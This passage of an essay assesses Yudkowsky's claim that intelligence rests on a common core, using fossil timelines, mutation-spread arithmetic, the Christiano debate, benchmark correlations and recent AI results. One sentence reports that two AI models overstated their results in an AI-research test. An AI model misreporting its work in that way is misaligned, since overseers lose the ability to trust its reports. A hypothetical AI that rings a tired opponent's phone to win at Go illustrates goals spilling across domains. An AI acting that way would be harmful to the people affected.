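Yudkowsky's report puts 3.2 million years between *Australopithecus* and *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million between *Homo erectus* and modern humans. If progress had been getting ten times harder, the later interval should have been much longer, but it was shorter. He acknowledges that these are only names scientists gave to certain fossils, and that the two intervals may have brought very different amounts of cognitive improvement. He answers, with what he admits is some hand-waving, that brain sizes, tools, campfires and the throat shapes needed for speech all seem to change at a steady or rising rate.

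Based on later finds, palaeoanthropologists now date the oldest known *Australopithecus* to a little over four million years ago, the oldest *Homo erectus* to about two million and the oldest *Homo sapiens* to about 300,000. The interval between the second and third, roughly 1.7 million years, is still shorter than the roughly 2.2 million years between the first and second.

Yudkowsky also argues from humans' lack of competitors. If each gain in intelligence were harder to achieve than the last, the leading species would slow down and others would follow closely. While our ancestors were developing full grammar, chimpanzees should have had time to develop a simple language without full grammar. He contrasts intelligence with poison, which millions of species use without any one of them dominating.

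But our species had competitors until recently. Several human species lived at the same time for most of the past two million years, and the Neanderthals disappeared only about 40,000 years ago. The gap between us and the next most intelligent species is partly a result of their extinction. This only partly answers Yudkowsky, because Neanderthals inherited many of their abilities from ancestors they shared with us, rather than catching up from far behind as he thinks chimpanzees should have done.

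The assumption of constant selection is weaker. Yudkowsky accepts in the 2013 report that selection on brains almost certainly intensified. A contest between two scorpions may depend on their armour, but one between two humans is more likely to depend on their brains, and increasingly so as hominids did more with them. He considers whether selection on brains became a thousand times stronger after *Homo erectus*. If so, the last 1.8 million years could contain as much selection for intelligence as all the earlier evolution of brains, and each additional unit of selection might have produced a smaller gain.

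The human brain looks like an enlarged chimpanzee brain, not the largely new organ one might expect from such intense selection. Yudkowsky doesn't count this as evidence against intense selection, because even strong selection can't quickly build complicated machinery whose parts depend on each other. If a mutation helps only in the presence of another, selection can't favour it much until the other is common. He also mentions a 2007 claim that human genetic change sped up a hundredfold after the start of agriculture, though much of that change may concern things like digesting milk and wheat. Stronger selection would explain why brain growth seems to accelerate, even if improvements didn't become easier. It would also mean that elapsed time is a poor measure of how much selection each improvement took.

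Luck could also mislead us, since nobody exists to notice the failures on planets where intelligence never evolved. Yudkowsky draws on Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, who conclude that if intelligence required several extremely unlikely "hard steps", those steps should be spaced roughly evenly across the history of the planets where it did evolve. The few million years between *Australopithecus* and us are too short to be a plausible hard step, so this kind of luck probably doesn't explain why the last stage in the evolution of human intelligence was quick.

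### The smallest gain that can spread

Yudkowsky's best reason for thinking that returns did not collapse comes from population genetics. A new mutation starts in one individual, and chance eliminates most mutations, even useful ones. Suppose carriers leave on average 1 + *s* times as many offspring as others do. The mutation then has a probability of about 2*s* of spreading to the whole population. If it does spread, this takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations, where *N* is the size of the population. For an advantage of 3% in a population of 500,000:

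chance of spreading ≈ 2 × 0.03 = 6%

time to spread ≈ 2 × ln(500,000) ÷ 0.03 ≈ 875 generations

Smaller advantages give the following results, at 25 years per generation.

| Advantage (*s*) | Chance of spreading | Generations | Years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3% | 6% | 875 | 22,000 |
| 0.3% | 0.6% | 8,750 | 220,000 |
| 0.03% | 0.06% | 87,500 | 2.2 million |

A mutation with a tenth of the fitness advantage is ten times less likely to spread and takes ten times as long if it does. A mutation with an advantage of 0.03% that arose in the first *Homo erectus* might still be spreading today. The mutations that spread throughout our species must therefore each have brought more than a tiny benefit. Stronger selection on brains doesn't remove this limit, because strong selection for a mutation means that its carriers have a large advantage. Yudkowsky concludes that three things can't all be true: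 that humans are only slightly smarter than chimpanzees, that selection for intelligence was intense, and that the benefit of each new mutation had fallen sharply. Under those conditions, there would have been very little evolution.

Population size makes little difference to how long a beneficial mutation takes to spread. Geneticists often estimate that our ancestors' effective population, roughly the number who contributed to later generations, was around 10,000. With that figure, a mutation with a 3% advantage takes about 600 generations to spread instead of 875.

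A more important limitation is that the formula concerns reproduction, not intelligence. If people prefer the cleverest available mate, someone only slightly cleverer than their rivals might have many more children. Small gains in intelligence could then spread quickly even if each was smaller than the last. Yudkowsky accepts this, and says that to the extent that it happened, we should expect less from similar gains in a machine, because being slightly better at a scientific problem brings no such disproportionate reward.

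The formula also describes a single new mutation that spreads to everyone. Geneticists have since found that traits such as height and performance on cognitive tests depend on thousands of genetic variants, most with tiny effects. Selection can change such a trait by making many existing variants slightly more common at once, without any of them having to spread to the whole population. Some of the changes that made us human may therefore have been much smaller than the table suggests.

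### Was evolution selecting for intelligence?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a different objection in "Takeoff speeds" (2018). He argued that chimpanzees were not mainly selected for using technology, doing science or accumulating culture, so it would not be surprising if simple changes made them much better at these things. Selection can also begin to favour a skill quite suddenly when an animal or its surroundings change. And although intelligence is extremely useful to groups of humans, selection acts on individuals, who gain almost nothing by passing knowledge to the next generation. Christiano concluded that evolution gradually improves the abilities it selects for, while other abilities can improve suddenly. He expected AI to improve more smoothly because its designers would aim for usefulness all along.

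If he is right, the lack of competitors is weak evidence, because chimpanzees were never competing at the skills on which we compare them. Fast progress is also less informative, because some easy improvements may have been available for millions of years before anything selected for them. Once something did, progress would have come in a burst, but we could not infer from it how hard improvements become after the easy ones run out.

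The AI researcher Richard Ngo assessed the objection in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020) and was only 50% confident that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. Selection for language may have been weak, because speakers need listeners and listeners risk being deceived, though many animals have evolved altruistic behaviour despite similar obstacles, often by starting among relatives. Ngo also describes how culture could have become valuable suddenly. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill passes through about ten people on average before someone gets it wrong, and raising the chance to 95% doubles that to about twenty. A small improvement in memory or attention could therefore make culture much more useful, and selection for it much stronger.

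In a conversation that MIRI published, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued about what human evolution implies for gains in intelligence. Yudkowsky repeated his point that human brains can build nuclear plants even though evolution shaped them for chipping flint handaxes and outwitting other humans. "Natural selection moves by adding genes, and not too many of them," he wrote, and he concluded that some fairly small addition to a chimpanzee must bring a great many abilities at once. He granted that progress should look somewhat different when designers aim directly for general ability. But he accused Christiano of arguing from ignorance, because Christiano pointed out that evolution and engineering differ without saying what returns he expected instead, or why.

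Yudkowsky and Christiano agree that small changes to a brain like a chimpanzee's can have enormous effects. Christiano's account explains why those changes might have come when they did, but not why skill with handaxes carried over to nuclear physics, so Yudkowsky's reply is good on that point. The reply gives less support to his argument from speed. To show that returns stayed high, he needs evidence that intelligence kept increasing long after selection began to favour it. The best evidence is that brains grew from about 600 cubic centimetres in *Homo habilis*, more than two million years ago, to more than twice that in Neanderthals and modern humans. That is a long time for a single burst of easy improvements, but the steady growth was in brain size, and nobody knows whether intelligence kept pace.

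### Speed and the common core

Fast evolution would also be some evidence for a common core. If human abilities depended on dozens of separate mental organs, each would have needed its own series of mutations, and any part that relied on another would have had to evolve after it. A few changes that helped with many tasks at once would have taken less time. In the 2021 conversation, Yudkowsky suggests, as an illustration rather than a finding, that chimpanzees already have a store of concepts and memories of events and skills, and that adding the ability to reflect produces a human.

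But separate improvements can evolve at the same time unless they depend on each other. Five million years is about 200,000 generations, and many unrelated mutations could have spread in that time. "Not too many" is a guess, because nobody knows how many genetic changes mattered. The human and chimpanzee genomes differ at around 35 million single letters of DNA. Most of these differences probably have no effect, and geneticists can't yet say how many of the rest made us more intelligent.

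Even if only a few changes were important, they might not have improved reasoning in general. Scientific American's article on the emergence of intelligence argues that human intelligence came mainly from refining one specialised ability, such as language, that proved to have much wider uses. This could have happened as fast as an improvement in general reasoning, and the surviving skulls and tools might look the same in either case.

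## How the claim fares against AI systems

Fossils can't show whether human intelligence grew out of one ability or several, but engineers can build and test systems with combinations of abilities that no animal has.

If very different tasks require much of the same mental work, as Yudkowsky claims, an AI system that masters one demanding task should not be far from mastering others. He illustrates the extremes with two deliberately silly positions. The first is that an AI could learn to drive blue cars and still be nowhere near driving red ones. But an AI that can drive any blue car on any road already does nearly all the work of driving a red one, and its designers would have to add something to stop it from doing so. The second is that a program can't play noughts and crosses without an algorithm deep enough to do everything a human does. Some tasks have specialised solutions, and Yudkowsky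 grants that Go turned out to be one of them, although some people had seriously predicted otherwise.

Real disagreements fall between these extremes. People disagree about whether an AI could be a superhumanly good engineer while understanding little about people, or make excellent predictions while still being far from able to act on its own. The more of human success they attribute to a common core, the smaller they expect the gaps between such abilities to be. They usually also expect high returns on cognitive investment, because improving a shared ability helps with every task that uses it.

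Yudkowsky adds that practical goals tend to span several domains. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, considered only legal moves. A general AI that was also trying to win might work out that a tired opponent plays worse, that a ringing phone wakes people up, and that some internet services can place calls. Knowing about phones would help it only if it also knew about sleep. The example explains why breadth would make a system powerful, but not why mastering Go should bring a system closer to it.

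The prediction is also easy to defend whatever the result. If skill at one task carries over to others, a defender can say the tasks shared some mental work, and if it doesn't, that the task was more like noughts and crosses, which doesn't need general ability. To test the prediction properly, someone has to say beforehand which tasks require general ability.

### The last step to human level

In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky argues that improving a mind should be no harder for engineers than it was for natural selection, because engineers can imagine a whole design and adjust it, while selection works only if every intermediate form is useful. Freely rotating wheels, for example, are very efficient, but evolution has produced them only a handful of times.

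Natural selection took far longer to reach *Homo erectus* than to get from there to us. Yudkowsky would therefore be astonished if engineers took 80 years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus* and then needed another 90 to reach ours. Humans and chimpanzees share most of their brain architecture, which he compares to a cake, with human intelligence as the icing. Engineers who can build the shared architecture should therefore be able to add the rest.

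He recognises a gap in this argument. Engineers could beat evolution at every stage and still find the early stages much easier than the last one. He considers this possible but unlikely, since no evidence suggests it. If someone from the future told him it had happened, he would guess that engineers had matched the performance of *Homo erectus* without building anything like one. Chess programs similarly beat people using methods that are useless for anything else.

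AI developers did take a different route. Language models, which learn to predict the next word of a text, could write essays before any robot could move through a forest like a chimpanzee. They learned from the products of human intelligence, so their developers could skip building many of the abilities that humans share with other primates. The models' rapid progress since then, from unreliable arithmetic in 2020 to original mathematics in 2026, is what Yudkowsky would expect of the last step from a primate mind to a human one. But it doesn't test his reasoning, which was about engineers who had first built most of a primate mind.

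### From Deep Blue to language models

Deep Blue could not play even a simpler board game such as draughts. AlphaGo's successors were broader. AlphaZero taught itself Go, chess and shogi, and MuZero added Atari video games. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares cite this as evidence that some methods are much more general than others. DeepMind used the same learning method across games but trained a separate network for each, so a network that had learned Go was no closer to playing chess.

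Protein structure prediction is a better test, because Yudkowsky had named it in advance. In a scenario in his 2013 report, an AI rewrites its own software and acquires more hardware until it is "smart enough to, for example, crack the problem of protein structure prediction". In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments, and it could do nothing outside molecular biology. The AI in the scenario goes on to design new proteins and build molecular factories, which AlphaFold did not do. Still, Yudkowsky had used the problem as a mark of great general ability, and a specialised system solved it. He had warned that people underestimate how much tasks have in common, but in this case he overestimated it.

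Language models fit his view much better. A single training process taught them to translate, summarise, write code and answer questions about law or medicine, and they replaced many programs that specialists had built for single tasks. But their training text is also extremely broad. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that internet text records the results of human thinking, from political argument to mathematical reasoning. A network might therefore acquire many separate skills because its training text contains examples of them all. This resembles the cultural explanation of human success, in which breadth comes from what a mind learns from others.

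The record is less favourable to another of Yudkowsky's expectations from 2013, that better algorithms would matter more than additional hardware. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, re-examined an estimate that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5 times per year. The computing used to train leading language models has grown faster, by a factor of ten every 1.2 years since 2017, or nearly seven times per year, according to data that Kearns presents.

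Gundlach and colleagues also found that the two kinds of progress depend on each other. Most of the efficiency gain they could explain came from the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage over older designs grows with the amount of computing, so the switch mattered as much as it did only because developers had the hardware to exploit it. On small models, they estimated that all the improvements together raised efficiency less than a hundredfold. This finding is relevant to forecasts of how fast AI will improve, but it doesn't settle whether AI's skills have a common core.

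### Do AI test scores share a common factor?

Models that do well on one test usually do well on others, as we would expect if one ability underlies many AI skills. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 tests rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73. Even tests from different categories had a median correlation of 0.68.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* goes further by using principal component analysis. The first component is the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much of the variation among models as possible. It captured about half, and gave every test a positive and fairly similar weight. A second, barely significant component was highest for models that were good at operating software and office tasks but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all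 versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness".

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found an even stronger common factor. The data covered 421 versions of AI models and 12 tests. Among the 96 versions with scores on every test, the first component explained 79% of the variation, well above the share that *g* typically explains in people. To see how much a single score misses, Zhu also predicted results on tests of professional and office work from the other tests. The average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation in those results, and three factors explained 81%. This small improvement disappeared with some of Zhu's prediction methods.

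Much of the common factor may just reflect progress over time. Newer models beat older ones at almost everything, so a sample that mixes old and new models will show strong correlations between test scores whatever the cause. When Zhu adjusted for release date, the leading factor's share of the tests' common variation fell from 75% to 60%. But the sample has so few models that the true drop could be anything from zero to about 33 percentage points.

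Model size has a similar effect. Kearns analysed 4,395 language models on 19 tasks and found a dominant factor that explained 72% of the common variation, but concluded that it was mostly a proxy for model size. Controlling for size lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. The remaining correlation could still come from training. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that developers train their models on overlapping collections of internet text and optimise them for well-known tests. Either practice could raise many scores together without any shared ability. Krakauer also found that the common factor weakened when models specialised for reasoning arrived in late 2024, but that result is based on four models.

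Even if size drives the factor, there could still be a common core. A larger network might be better at some general kind of thinking, or it might just have room for more separate skills, and either would raise every score. Epoch AI calls these possibilities "deep" and "contingent". In the contingent case, developers must do unrelated work to improve each skill, and they do it because customers want them all. Epoch AI took Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent case, since Anthropic had concentrated on programming and its models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. A year later, though, Claude was producing outstanding mathematics, either because other skills had carried over or because Anthropic had worked on mathematics too.

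Experiments that train a model on one skill and then test it on others are more informative than tables of scores. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared more than 20 models trained to reason and found that most of those that excelled at mathematics did not show matching gains in other fields. They then trained one model on mathematics alone in two ways. The model also improved in other fields when it learned by trial and error, with rewards for correct answers, but it often got worse in those fields when it learned by imitating worked solutions. Skills can therefore carry over between domains in these systems, but a model that performs well in one domain may not improve in others.

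### A famous proof and poor research judgement

In *The Power of Intelligence*, published by MIRI, Yudkowsky lists feats that sound absurd when credited to a single power: a trip to Mars, a unified theory of physics, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and cures for cancer and ageing. The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge had guided the approach, but Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) as saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

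This supports Yudkowsky more than Deep Blue or AlphaFold did, because people also use Claude to write software and draft letters. Yet models of the same kind have done badly at tasks that seem closely related to mathematical research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which AI models tried to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The human method lets a model teach itself from its own earlier mistakes, and the tested models had never seen it. After experiments that cost thousands of dollars, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models overstated their results. The standard was hard, because most human researchers' ideas never do as well as a published success.

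Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models to pick the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs that experts had already judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026), two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. Coin flips on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so the differences among the models mean little, but all of them scored well below the human estimate.

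A likely explanation is that some kinds of success are much easier to check than others. A model can try thousands of proofs and learn from a program that rejects the bad ones, but no program can reject a bad research proposal. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that AI agents now make progress on tasks with easily verifiable results, while AI research as a whole is much more open-ended. Ordinary office work can be open-ended too. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave real tasks from Epoch AI's own work to six models, including the two that led the group's index of general capability, and none met the group's standard for employees.

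If most ability across domains came from a common core, a model that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis should need little further training to judge research well. The newer models' results on TASTE show no sign of this so far, but the gap between their mathematical ability and their research judgment may not last. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities AI research requires are improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

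### Many tools, or one capacity?

Hanson would expect uneven results like these. In *I Still Don't Get Foom* (2014), he treats intelligence as the ability to do mental tasks, "averaged over many tasks". That average can rise even if no single ability is responsible. He expects machines to become better than people at nearly everything, but through a great many separate tools and improvements developed by many different groups. AlphaFold fits this description, and so does the money that AI companies now spend on training data for particular industries. The early success of language models fits it less well, since one method made so many separate tools obsolete.

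The AI researcher Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, rejects the idea of general intelligence even for people. In a 2025 podcast interview, he called human intelligence "super specialized". One of his arguments starts from the optic nerve, which has about a million fibres. If each carries a single bit, there are 2^(2^1,000,000) ways of sorting the signals into two classes. A brain that takes a few quadrillion bits to describe can represent only a tiny fraction of them. LeCun has also proposed a thought experiment in which a device scrambles the fibres of the optic nerve. The brain would receive the same information but probably could not learn to see well, because it relies on neighbouring points arriving together.

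LeCun's argument shows that people can't learn everything, which Yudkowsky and Soares already accept. Nearly all of his possible classifications have no pattern, and no creature would gain anything by learning them. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* compares humans with other animals instead. A peregrine falcon would drown in the sea and a sperm whale can't fly, but people have built machines that fly faster than the falcon and dive deeper than the whale. Human brains may be specialised for a world with regular patterns and still be far more general than those of other species.

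The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, object to ranking minds on a single scale. They define general intelligence much as Yudkowsky does, but without the condition about resources. A mind could pursue countless goals in countless environments, and there is no neutral way to decide how much each should count, so equally plausible formulas could give the same system very different scores. They expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some tasks and surprisingly bad at others. They would therefore not treat a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as evidence of broad ability, or a poor score on TASTE as evidence against it.

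Yudkowsky could accept most of this, since he had already allowed that his definition might leave some minds unranked. He disagrees with Chilson and Schwitzgebel about whether general intelligence is a unified capacity. They acknowledge that a single scale loses less information when abilities are more strongly correlated, and test scores among AI models are strongly correlated. But a scale that works well for comparing AI models may fail when people are added, because some tests are trivial for people and hard for AI, and others are the reverse.

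In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue that researchers can measure breadth without settling this dispute. They define a model's generality as its expected performance across a range of tasks, without assuming anything about what produces that performance. Their measure fits Yudkowsky's definition, but it can't support his claim about a common core, because a collection of specialist programs could score just as well.

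In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares judge generality by how much a system learns, not by how much it already knows. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis rates well by this standard because no model could have memorised a proof that nobody had found. The attempts to invent a training method rate poorly. Two newer models did better at the same task, but they already knew the human method.

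Language models also need far more examples than people do. A child hears roughly 100 million words by the age of 13, while developers train leading models on trillions. The models have become very broad without learning as efficiently as people do.
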